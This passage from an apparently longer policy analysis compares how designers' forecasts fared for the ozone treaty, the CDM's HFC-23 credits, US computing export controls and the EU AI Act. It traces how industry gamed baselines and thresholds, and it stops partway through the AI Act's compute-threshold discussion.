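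The ozone layer is recovering more slowly than scientists first expected. In a 2002 UN assessment, they estimated that ozone over Antarctica would return to its 1980 level by about 2050. In the 2022 assessment, they revised that date to about 2066 and estimated that ozone over most of the world would recover by about 2040.

The treaty looks much better when compared with what would probably have happened without it. In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world in which production of ozone-destroying chemicals kept growing by 3 percent a year. In that simulation, two thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. This is probably too bleak, since governments would surely have reacted before then, and the United States had already banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978. But even a much smaller loss would have done great harm. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might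 be Doomed to Fail* (2021) reports that the treaty gets credit for preventing hundreds of millions of cases of skin cancer.

The treaty also slowed global warming, because CFCs trap heat. The negotiators mentioned the chemicals' "potential climatic effects" in the preamble, so they anticipated this benefit, but few people expected it to be so large. In 2007, atmospheric scientists calculated that by 2010 the treaty would be preventing roughly five times as many emissions a year as Kyoto's first targets were supposed to cut.

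The substitutes put part of that benefit at risk. Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and don't harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Chemists could have predicted in 1987 that HFCs would add to warming. The effect became large as demand for air conditioning grew in developing countries.

The adjustment clause couldn't be used to limit HFCs, because they weren't on the treaty's list. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *An Unparalleled Opportunity for Copenhagen* recounts that Micronesia and Mauritius proposed adding them in May 2009, and that Mexico, Canada and the United States made a similar proposal four months later. Members adopted the Kigali Amendment only in October 2016. It requires most industrial countries to cut HFCs by 85 percent by 2036, but it binds only the countries that ratify it. The treaty's designers had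 made it quick to tighten limits on listed chemicals but slow to add new ones.

### How destroying HFC-23 earned money

Another substitute for CFCs was HCFC-22, a refrigerant that also serves as a raw material for Teflon. It does some damage to ozone, but the ozone treaty initially let developing countries expand production until 2015. Making HCFC-22 also produces a little HFC-23, a waste gas that factories in developing countries released into the air.

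The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on industrial countries' greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012. Under its Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), these countries could exceed their limits if they paid for equal reductions in developing countries, which had no limits. A project earned one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide it prevented, or the equivalent in another gas. The designers wanted to make compliance cheaper and help developing countries grow more cleanly. They mainly had energy projects in mind.

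The reductions had to be "additional", meaning they wouldn't have happened without the credits. To check this, the CDM's Executive Board compared a project's emissions with a baseline, an estimate of what the plant would otherwise have emitted. If the baseline was too high, the plant received credits for reductions that never happened, and whoever bought those credits could emit more.

HFC-23 traps about 11,700 times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide, so destroying one tonne earned 11,700 credits. At $10 each they were worth $117,000. Destruction cost roughly $5,000, including equipment, on figures that Schneider, Graichen and Stricker (2004), in *Submission to the CDM Executive Board on HFC-23 CDM projects*, took from an industry workshop. Using their prices, and assuming that a plant produces 3 tonnes of HFC-23 for every 100 tonnes of HCFC-22, the sums for one tonne of HCFC-22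 are:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| HFC-23 produced | 30 kg |
| Credits earned for destroying it | 351 |
| Value of credits at $10 each | $3,510 |
| Cost of destroying the HFC-23 | $150 |
| Cost of making the HCFC-22 | $1,700 |
| Profit if the plant throws the HCFC-22 away | $1,660 |

At any credit price above about $5.30, a plant could have made money by producing HCFC-22 that nobody wanted.

Developing countries made about 237,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 in 2005. At the same ratio and prices, destroying all the HFC-23 would have cost about $36 million a year, while the credits would have been worth about $830 million. In Marketplace's *Greenhouse gas cuts hurt by loophole leak* (2007), the researcher Michael Wara complained that the credits were sending rich countries' money into this one industry.

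### The warning and the response

Schneider and his co-authors at the Öko-Institut, a German research institute, sent their calculations to the Board in October 2004, before it had issued any credits. They predicted that plants would make more HCFC-22, that companies might build new plants just to earn credits, and that governments would have a reason not to require the destruction of HFC-23 by law. They thought these effects would probably outweigh the emission reductions. They preferred to take HFC-23 out of the credit market and pay for its destruction through a body such as the Multilateral Fund, although they admitted this might take longer.

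The Board had already ordered a review of its rules that September, according to the UNFCCC (2005), the UN climate body. It kept HFC-23 in the market but limited what plants could claim:

- Only plants that had operated for at least three years between 2000 and 2004 could take part.
- A plant could earn credits only on HCFC-22 output up to its highest yearly level in that period.
- It could claim HFC-23 only up to its lowest yearly ratio to HCFC-22 in that period, and never above 3 percent.

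Schneider and colleagues had recommended a maximum of 2 percent. They pointed out that DuPont's plant in Louisville achieved 1.37 percent, which DuPont found worthwhile because it wasted less material.

### How plants behaved under the caps

By mid-2010, HFC-23 projects had received 52 percent of all CDM credits issued, according to the CDM Meth Panel's *Note on AM0001*, from the Board's technical advisers. That year an environmental group examined 163 monitoring reports from the plants. CDM Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010) describes three patterns:

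- Ratios. At most plants the ratio of HFC-23 to HCFC-22 had varied considerably before the credits. Afterwards, eleven plants kept it at or just above the highest level they could claim.
- Output. One plant made 15 to 20 tonnes of HCFC-22 a day until it reached its yearly cap. It then cut production or shut down, and started again on the first day of the next crediting year.
- Periods without credits. Two plants used up their yearly allowance so early that they earned nothing for a whole monitoring period. In those months, both produced much less HFC-23 per tonne of HCFC-22.

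The last pattern is the closest to an experiment, because it compares the same plant with and without the incentive. One of the two plants, in Changshu in China, could claim credits for a ratio of HFC-23 to HCFC-22 of up to 1.64 percent, but its ratio fell to 1.1 percent when it couldn't earn credits. Keeping the ratio at 1.1 percent all the time would have cost the plant about $630 in lost credits per tonne of HCFC-22, at $10 a credit.

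Eleven plants are very unlikely to have settled just above their most profitable ratio by chance. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, reached the same conclusion in a peer-reviewed journal, seven years after predicting the problem. The CDM Meth Panel found that the Changshu plant's output had been in its usual range during those months, and that twelve plants stopped production on reaching their caps. There might still be innocent explanations, because the panel observed that the ratio also depends on how hard a plant is running and how old its catalyst is, and two plants are a small sample.

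The World Bank, which had invested in the credits, published a defence of the crediting rules. In it, the Bank dismissed all the evidence of abuse, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency (2010).

The effect on the climate is less certain than the overpayment. Some plants destroyed HFC-23 above their caps without receiving credits for it, and economists later estimated that these uncredited reductions were about equal to the false reductions that did earn credits. If so, buyers paid far too much, but the projects may not have increased total emissions. The caps are probably part of the reason. In Russia, where a similar Kyoto scheme operated, *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects* (2015) found that every project of this type increased its production of waste gas.

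### Could the Board have refused?

*Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Calel 2011), a comment on Schneider's article, argues that a stricter baseline would not be enough, because the Board would issue bad credits even if it knew the true baseline. Suppose a company can earn $10 million from an ordinary investment that emits 5 units of greenhouse gas. It could instead build a chemical plant that emits 100 units, or 10 if it destroys its waste gas. The plant would earn $8 million without credits and $15 million with them.

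The Board would prefer that the company didn't build the plant. But once the plant exists, it will emit 100 units without credits and 10 with them, so the Board issues the credits. The company expects this and builds the plant. Emissions there rise from 5 to 10, and the company receives 90 units of credits, which allow their buyers to emit 90 units more. Total emissions rise by 95. The Board could announce beforehand that it would refuse credits, but the company would have no reason to believe it.

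This explains how the people running a scheme can foresee a harm and still reward it. But the Board was firmer than Calel's model implies. It never gave credits to HCFC-22 plants built after the qualifying period, even though China wanted them included. This refusal harmed the climate, because those plants could go on releasing their HFC-23.

In 2010 the Board suspended the crediting rules, and the European Union then barred the credits from its carbon market from 2013, according to Carbon Market Watch's *HFC-23 saga continues*. The Board also discussed lowering the 3 percent maximum to 1.0 or 1.2 percent, the options in the CDM Executive Board's *Request to the Meth Panel related to the draft revised methodology AM0001*. But new rules did not apply to crediting periods already under way. In a press release, PR Newswire's *Massive climate subsidies to super greenhouse gas industry to continue*,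 campaigners complained that projects would keep earning credits under the old rules and that European companies could use the credits until May 2013.

BusinessGreen's *World facing climate bomb of supergreenhouse gases* reported a warning that producers would release HFC-23 once the credits ended and nobody paid them to destroy it. Atmospheric measurements later showed that global HFC-23 emissions reached a record in 2018, although China and India had reported large cuts. In October 2016 India ordered its producers to destroy the gas at their own expense, and the Kigali Amendment requires its members to destroy it as far as practicable. Governments could have used either approach in 2004, at a small fraction of what the credits cost.

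### Why one set of errors cost so much more

The ozone treaty limited quantities that governments could count. When its designers overestimated the cost of substitutes, countries paid less than expected and the limits still applied. The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) gave plants carbon credits for the difference between their actual emissions and an estimate of what they would have emitted otherwise. Nobody could observe what they would have emitted, and the main evidence for the estimate was the plants' own records. Any error in the plants' favour increased their profits and allowed somebody else to emit more.

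Companies' incentives to support reform were also opposite in the two cases. DuPont and other large chemical companies expected to sell the substitutes for CFCs, so they could profit from a faster phase-out. Almost everyone involved in the HFC-23 trade gained from keeping the rules unchanged. Producers earned more from credits for destroying their waste than from selling their product, European companies got cheap credits, and the Chinese government taxed its producers' credit revenue at 65 percent.

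The ozone treaty's members were also lucky. The adjustment clause let them either tighten or relax limits, and they might have relaxed them if substitutes had proved expensive. The clause made it easier to act on new information, which happened to favour stronger protection.

The two institutions also affected each other. In 2007 the ozone treaty's members used the adjustment clause to bring the phase-out of HCFC-22 as a refrigerant in developing countries forward to 2030. This was good for ozone, but the CDM Meth Panel warned that it could make the credit problem worse. If demand for HCFC-22 fell below the plants' caps, the plants would still have a reason to produce up to those caps to earn credits.

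### The four questions for each institution

| Question | Ozone treaty | HFC-23 credits |
|---|---|---|
| What did the designers say would happen? | CFC use in industrial countries would halve by the late 1990s, and members would then decide how much further to go. | Rich countries would meet their targets more cheaply by paying for real reductions, and poorer countries would develop more cleanly. |
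| What did happen? | Industrial countries ended almost all CFC use by 1996, for less than expected. The treaty also slowed warming, but HFCs offset part of that benefit. | Plants destroyed a great deal of HFC-23, at a price far above its cost, and many adjusted production to earn more credits. |
| Who foresaw the difference? | The negotiators expected to revise their limits, but nobody knew how quickly substitutes would arrive. Scientists could have predicted that HFCs would cause warming. | Schneider and colleagues described the incentive in 2004 and calculated the credit price at which it would become extreme. |
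| What produced it? | New science and cheaper substitutes arrived, and the adjustment clause let members act on both within months. | The Board paid the market price for a very cheap reduction, relied on a baseline that plants could influence, and applied corrections only to later crediting periods. |

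## United States export controls on computing, 1991–2026

American export controls are even easier to revise than the ozone treaty's limits. The Commerce Department can usually rewrite one without a vote in Congress, and when it considers the matter urgent, it can put the new version into effect before taking comments. It has used this power in two long attempts to keep powerful computing from rival countries, one in the 1990s and one that began in 2022. Because the controls worked in much the same way both times, comparing the two attempts is a fair test of whether designers learn from precedent.

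### The supercomputer threshold

In the 1990s officials wanted to stop other countries from using American supercomputers to design missiles and nuclear weapons. An exporter can't see what a buyer will calculate, so the rule used speed as a proxy. In 1991 anyone exporting a computer that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) needed a licence.

Ordinary computers soon passed that speed. The government raised the threshold to 1,500 in 1994, 7,000 in 1996 and 12,300 in 1999, according to *The governance misspecification problem*, and then to 20,000, 28,000 and 85,000 within about a year. In January 2002 President Bush announced a rise to 190,000, nearly a thousand times the original figure, according to *Export Controls* (2002) by GAO, which audits the government for Congress. The limits varied by country from 1996, and the figures given here from that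 year on applied to about fifty countries that worried officials, including China, Russia and India.

By 2000 officials were basing the export limit on manufacturers' sales forecasts. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) describes how they chose 28,000 that August. The industry expected an eight-processor computer rated at 26,000 to be widely available early in 2001, so they set the limit slightly above that. Refusing a licence for a computer that anyone can buy elsewhere achieves little, but the method depended on a powerful computer being a single machine.

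Engineers had already learned to divide a large calculation among many small computers that work at the same time and exchange results over a network. In late 2000 manufacturers were about to sell a four-processor computer, rated at roughly 24,000 MTOPS, that could be exported without a licence. Three of them would add up to 72,000 on paper. Actual clusters of easily available parts had reached about 70,000, two and a half times the licensing limit, and a research centre in India had built its own cluster. Officials at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build, because staff without the right software had to schedule everything by hand. The controls may still have inconvenienced foreign weapons designers, but they couldn't keep the designers from getting the computing power.

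### Why the threshold lasted until 2006

The Commerce Department's advisers reported the 70,000 figure in May 1999. The documents suggest a few reasons why the government kept using MTOPS for another seven years.

No one was required to tell Congress that the system had failed. GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* recounts that in 1997 exporters sent several fast computers to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a Chinese military user without a licence. Congress responded with a law that required exporters to give notice of such sales and the president to justify each rise in the threshold. The president's reports in 2000 discussed clusters in general terms but did not say that they had exceeded the limit. Including this, GAO wrote, "would have revealed that the computer control system was ineffective". The August report also covered only 22 of the 172 military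 uses that a government-sponsored study had listed.

There was also no obvious replacement. An advisory committee examined three other measures of speed, but none dealt with clusters. The Commerce and Defense Departments largely accepted GAO's findings but refused to convene a panel of experts, saying that they were already reviewing the matter. When GAO asked for evidence of the review, they supplied none. Raising the threshold was much easier and gave computer makers most of what they wanted, so few people probably had a reason to demand a new system.

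In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a different measure of speed. That June, GAO found that the president's justification for the new threshold still didn't meet all the requirements of the 1998 law, according to LegiStorm's list of GAO reports.

### The chip controls of October 2022

The 1990s policy had accepted that rivals would keep improving, as long as the United States stayed ahead. President Biden's national security advisor, Jake Sullivan, abandoned that policy in a 2022 speech, saying that staying "a couple of generations ahead" was no longer enough and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). Kevin Wolf, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under President Obama, calls the speech "a transformational document" in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*.

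Three weeks later the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the new rules, whose official aims were narrower than Sullivan's. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) says that China was using advanced chips to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and abuse human rights. The difference in aims makes success hard to judge, because a rule could keep chips from the Chinese army without widening America's lead in AI, or the reverse.

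The rules had four main parts:

- Chips. Exporters needed a licence for a chip that both scored at least 4,800 on an index of processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 and H100, the main chips for training AI models, exceeded both limits.
- Factories. Suppliers needed a licence to equip Chinese factories that made processors of the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or anything more advanced. (A smaller number means a newer generation.) There were similar limits for memory chips. BIS would normally refuse if the factory was Chinese-owned.
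- Tools. Exporters also needed a licence to supply parts with which China could build its own chipmaking machines.
- People. Americans could no longer help the restricted factories without permission.

The rules also covered chips that foreign companies made with American technology, so Chinese designers could no longer have their best chips made in Taiwan.

AI developers train their largest models on thousands of linked chips, and a chip that exchanges data slowly is less useful in a cluster. The drafters limited the speed at which chips could exchange data, which addressed the weakness that had made the supercomputer threshold ineffective, whether or not they had that weakness in mind.

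### What officials predicted

Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, answered questions about the rules that month at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. The transcript, CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), is unusually good evidence of what a designer expected, because the questioners pressed him on side effects:

- Chinese companies would "of course" try to get around the rules, and BIS would look for ways to stop them.
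- The Netherlands and Japan, which make essential chipmaking machines, would agree to similar controls "in the near term".
- China was spending heavily on its own chips, and he "wouldn't discount Chinese ingenuity", but the ban on parts for tools would slow it enough.
- The threshold would not rise as chips improved. It was a floor, and he expected "to be standing on that floor".

Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another think tank, expected more. He told Fortune (2022) that the United States had in effect said to China, "you will not achieve your number one goal".

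The prediction about allies came true within a year, when both countries introduced their own controls. This also answered an early criticism in CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023), which had objected to Washington acting alone.

### Redesign, smuggling and rented chips

Nvidia found a way around the rule in about a month. A chip needed a licence only if it exceeded the limits on both processing speed and data exchange. The data exchange limit tailored the rule to AI clusters, but it also gave Nvidia an easy way to avoid it. The company kept the A100's processing speed, cut its data exchange to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the result in China as the A800. It later did the same with the H100, producing the H800.

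In October 2023 BIS removed the data-exchange condition and added a limit on performance per unit of chip area, to stop companies from avoiding the rule by using many small chips. It waived the usual 30-day delay. *The governance misspecification problem* reports that Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said that if companies redesigned a chip around a limit again, she would control it "the very next day". The October revision came much faster than anything in the 1990s, but the A800 had already been on sale for almost a year.

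Nvidia's next redesign, the H20, lasted longer. It scored about 2,400 on the processing index, half the limit, but moved data in and out of memory faster than the H100. Memory speed matters a great deal when a company runs a finished model for its users, a use the drafters hadn't tried to limit. The government didn't require a licence for the H20 until April 2025. Nvidia then took a $5.5 billion charge, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026).

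Other buyers broke the law. In 2025 CNAS researchers estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range mostly reflects how little is known about the smuggling. CSIS reported that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made more than two million components for Huawei's AI chips after intermediaries hid who the customer was. Estevez had acknowledged in 2022 that BIS had one export control officer in Beijing, though he stressed that agents and intelligence staff supported that officer.

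Chinese companies could also rent computing power abroad. A data centre in Malaysia could buy Nvidia's best chips and let a Chinese developer use them over the internet, without the chips entering China. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had long advised that supplying computing power in this way wasn't an export. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

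In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published a rule on the worldwide diffusion of AI chips. It limited exports to most countries, although a customer could buy about 1,700 advanced chips a year without a licence. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally repeal it until November 2026. The rule "has never been enforced", according to the official repeal text quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

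The same November rule finally covered rented chips. It took effect on 19 November, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know will give Chinese companies more than 12 million points of processing performance, the combined score of 758 H100s. They also need one for most shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the control can also apply to chips installed years ago if the data centre starts renting them to Chinese companies.

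The limit counts all the chips in "linked data centers" that share their work, so a developer can't avoid it by splitting one job across several sites. Officials had needed a rule of this kind in 1999. The limit still has an obvious gap, because chips in American data centers have never been exported, so Chinese companies can rent as many as the owners allow.

Forecasts of the rule's effects already differ. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies expects the rule to cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year. Nvidia expects no effect on its total revenue, since other customers are waiting for the chips.

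### Washington relents and Beijing refuses

In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. The H200 scores 15,832 on the processing index, more than three times Estevez's floor. In January 2026 BIS formally began to consider applications case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which include that China could receive at most half as many chips as American customers and that each chip had to pass through the United States for testing and a 25 percent tariff.

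In 2022 the government expected to slow China by refusing to sell it chips. Officials later came to fear that cutting China off was helping its chipmakers. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* says they concluded that selling the H200 while holding back newer chips could slow China's push for independence.

In spring 2026 the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each, but the companies held back after guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Chinese officials wanted companies to use domestic chips, and they reportedly worried that someone could tamper with the H200s as they passed through the United States. If so, Beijing had a reason to refuse the chips because of the route Washington used to collect its tariff.

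By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. A few large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the quarter to 25 October, but on 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason. Jensen Huang, the chief executive who had lobbied hardest for the sales, had left days before the decision, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

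China's foreign ministry called the remote-access rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted but did not specify them (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

### Chinese chips, computing and models since 2022

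In August 2023 Huawei began selling a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. US officials had meant to keep Chinese factories from advancing that far. TSMC had first mass-produced such chips only five years earlier, which undercut Fortune's claim that Chinese technology was "already decades behind". But SMIC had made a simpler 7-nanometre chip before the US rules of October 2022, so those rules did not prompt the breakthrough.

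Quantity has been a bigger problem for China than quality. Jeffrey Kessler, Estevez's successor, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. Three times that many H200s are waiting in Hong Kong. Kessler had a policy to defend, and Huawei's output has probably risen since, but Chinese companies would hardly have paid smugglers if domestic chips had been plentiful. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

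Chinese models have stayed closer to American ones than the difference in chips would suggest. On a popular ranking based on users' votes, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, according to Stanford's AI Index. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Test scores don't measure how many customers a company can serve, and a shortage of chips may harm that capacity more than it harms the scores.

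### Two readings of the same record

Supporters of the controls say they slowed China. Critics, including Huang, say they gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Both claims could be true, although people usually treat them as incompatible.

Suppose, with invented figures, that Chinese developers now have 100 units of computing power, 40 from Chinese chips and 60 from American ones that they bought, rented or smuggled. If, without the controls, they would have had 200 units, only 10 of them from Chinese chips, then the controls halved China's computing power and quadrupled the amount supplied by Chinese chips. The supporters and the critics would both be right. If China would instead have had 110 units, 38 of them from Chinese chips, because Beijing was going to subsidise its chipmakers anyway, then the controls did very little good or harm.

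A diligent researcher could estimate the 100 and the 40. Nobody can observe the other figures, and they are hard to estimate because no similar country escaped the controls. The trend before 2022 is a poor guide because the United States had been restricting Huawei since 2019. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, and it has also expanded production of older chips that the controls did not cover, which suggests much of the growth would have happened without them. Beijing may have refused the H200 because it was following its old plan, or because it had learned since 2022 that American supplies can stop suddenly.

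The controls have probably deprived Chinese developers of a good deal of computing power so far and also strengthened demand for Chinese chips. A shortage hurts immediately, while a domestic industry takes years to build, so the controls will tend to look better in 2026 than in 2035.

In *As Large of a Lead as Possible*, Klumpp and Hensing (2024) consider technological supremacy a reasonable strategy for American security despite its drawbacks, but think willing cooperation among allies would serve it best.

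### Which surprises were avoidable

Estevez expected evasion, and anyone who had read about the 1990s could have expected redesign. But foreseeing these responses was not enough for officials to know how quickly they would have to react. Renting is the worst example, because the gap was in BIS's own published advice and stayed open for four years.

The drop in the computing power needed for training was more of a surprise. In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a model close to the best American ones, and reported that the final training run had used 2,048 H800s and cost about $5.6 million, excluding research and earlier experiments. Nvidia had slowed the H800's data exchange to satisfy BIS, and DeepSeek's engineers had written software to compensate. Estevez's predictions hadn't allowed for developers needing less computing power, even though OpenAI had published figures in 2020 showing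 rapid gains in efficiency. The drafters could have known about the trend, but not who would exploit it or when. More efficient methods also help American companies, which can use them on far more chips, so they undermine a fixed threshold more than an American lead.

The largest error was failing to anticipate a change in US policy. In an hour of questions about China, allies and companies, nobody asked Estevez whether a later president would abandon the floor. Few people would have predicted that in 2022, since Trump had started the campaign against Huawei in his first term. But the same power that let BIS correct its rule within days in 2023 let the next administration restrict the H20, permit it again three months later and then license a much stronger chip.

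### The four questions for both rounds

1. In the 1990s officials said that a speed threshold would keep powerful computers from foreign weapons designers. In 2022 they said that the chip controls would deny China's military advanced chips, slow its chip industry and preserve as large a lead as possible.
2. Clusters made the first threshold ineffective by 1999. The chip controls made computing scarcer and dearer in China, but its best models have stayed within about a year of America's, and by late 2026 Beijing was turning away chips that Washington was willing to sell. There is little public evidence about the effect on China's military.
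3. Government scientists and auditors described the clustering problem in print years before the government gave up MTOPS. In 2022 Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, asked Estevez directly whether the controls would push China to build its own industry, and Estevez took the possibility seriously. Hardly anyone publicly predicted that the United States would reverse itself, or that China would then refuse the chips.
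4. In both rounds the drafters limited individual products when what mattered was the total computing power a buyer could assemble, and sellers and buyers exploited the difference. The later officials had learned to revise quickly and to think about linked chips, but they didn't write limits on the total until January 2025. The government never enforced those limits, and it replaced them with a different one only in November 2026. After 2024 much of the gap between forecast and outcome came from decisions in Washington and Beijing that no choice of threshold could have prevented.

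## The European Union's AI Act, 2021–2026

American officials can rewrite an export control without asking Congress, but changing the main text of the European Union's AI Act, which took more than three years to negotiate, requires another law. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, has to publish an impact assessment with any major proposal, so in April 2021 the Act's designers gave numerical estimates of the effects they expected.

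The Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring. It allows "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or controlling a safety part in a machine, if the provider meets requirements on data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. Chatbots and deepfakes need a label, and most other systems face no new duties. The Act's cost therefore depends heavily on how many systems count as high-risk.

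### The cost forecast

The European Commission expected "no more than 5% to 15%" of AI applications to be high-risk. It reached its estimate of the total cost in four steps:

1. Work on data, documentation and information for users would cost a supplier at most about €10,000 per system.
2. Companies would do about a third of this work anyway. That left €6,000 to €7,000, which the Commission put at 4 to 5 percent of the cost of developing an average system.
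3. European investment in AI would reach at most €65 billion in 2025, so compliance would cost about €3 billion if the duties applied to every system.
4. They would apply to only 5 to 15 percent of systems, so the total would be €100 million to €500 million.

Outside checks would add about €100 million. The officials conceded they couldn't estimate the costs precisely, because legislators had not yet decided which uses were high-risk. They arrived at 5 to 15 percent by reasoning that high-risk uses were supposed to be exceptional, so the figure reflected their intent more than a forecast.

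Critics expected the Act to cost far more. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, predicted that it would cut European investment in AI by 20 percent, according to Tech Monitor. CEPS (2021), written by researchers who had worked on the Commission's cost study, replied that the critics had applied the costs to all AI systems, while the study assumed they would apply to only 10 percent.

The critics had a better point about the cost of quality management systems, the internal procedures that a provider of high-risk AI must set up. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff left this cost out of their estimate on the grounds that most companies making AI systems already had such procedures. That is plausible for a maker of medical devices but much less so for a start-up that sells hiring software. The Commission's own supporting study put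 the first-year cost for a company with 50 employees and one product at €216,000 to €319,000, at least thirty times the headline figure per system.

### How many systems are high-risk?

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, challenged the 10 percent assumption in March 2022. In *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (Voss, 2022), he called the definition of high-risk systems expansive and asked for a new assessment.

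A year later, appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) tested the draft rules on 106 systems that companies use in areas such as purchasing, marketing and human resources. The researchers, from a German initiative that promotes AI in industry, put 19 systems in the high-risk class and 44 in the low-risk class. They thought one might be illegal and couldn't classify the other 42. For example, the drafts didn't make clear whether software that predicts when a machine will need repairs is a "safety component" of that machine.

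*Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a newer study by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, covers 628 German AI start-ups. A language model classified their products under the final text of the Act, and lawyers reviewed the results. Of the 559 start-ups that could be classified, 142 had at least one high-risk use.

| Source | What it counted | High-risk share |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, 2021 | All AI applications (forecast) | 5–15% |
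| appliedAI, 2023 | 106 systems used inside companies | 18%, or up to 58% with the unclear cases |
| appliedAI Institute for Europe, 2026 | 559 start-ups, each judged by its riskiest use | 25.4% |

The Institute concludes that the Commission's estimate doesn't apply to German start-ups, but the Commission was forecasting a share of applications, and these start-ups had about four uses each. If each of the 142 had only one high-risk use, about 6.5 percent of all uses would be high-risk, near the bottom of the Commission's range. If all their uses were high-risk, the share would be about a quarter. The study also did not account for an exemption for systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, which would lower the figure further.

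So the Commission may have been right about the share. The 2023 study's more damaging finding is that people who build and use AI couldn't tell whether two fifths of their systems were high-risk. The appliedAI researchers expected companies to treat these doubtful systems as high-risk, but EU officials told the researchers that most of them could be low-risk. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on which systems are high-risk by February 2026. The Commission published a draft in May and, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026), took comments until 23 June.

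### The missing models

The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, which can write a poem, summarise a contract or rank job applicants. The Commission's definition of AI, which it called "technology neutral and future proof", was broad enough to cover ChatGPT, but the proposal sorted systems by their intended purpose. The developer of a general-purpose model could say that it had no particular purpose and so was not subject to the high-risk requirements. A company that built a hiring tool on that model would have had to meet them, often without knowing how the model had been trained.

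The drafters could have anticipated this. Ten months before the proposal, OpenAI had released GPT-3, which could already do many different tasks. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, urged the Commission in August 2021 to cover general-purpose systems. National governments discussed several versions of such a rule over the next year and had nearly agreed on one by the time ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

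In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for duties on every developer of general-purpose AI models. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation instead, partly to protect European start-ups such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Under a compromise the negotiators reached in December, all providers of general-purpose models would have to document them, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" would also have to test for and reduce dangers, secure the models and report serious incidents.

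### Choosing 10^25

The compromise required a way to identify the second group, and negotiators settled on a compute threshold. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has systemic risk. The Commission explained that this captured the most advanced models of the day, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The negotiators had fitted the number to existing products, as American officials did when they set speed limits for computers in the 1990s.

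President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used a threshold of 10^26 for most models. No model was known to have crossed it, so the order was aimed at the next generation. It also required less than the AI Act, mainly reports to the government on training, security and test results. Epoch AI thinks the first model to cross 10^26 was Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order.

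A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, and an official can check the estimate with simple arithmetic. For most language models, the number of operations is roughly

6 × number of parameters × number of tokens,

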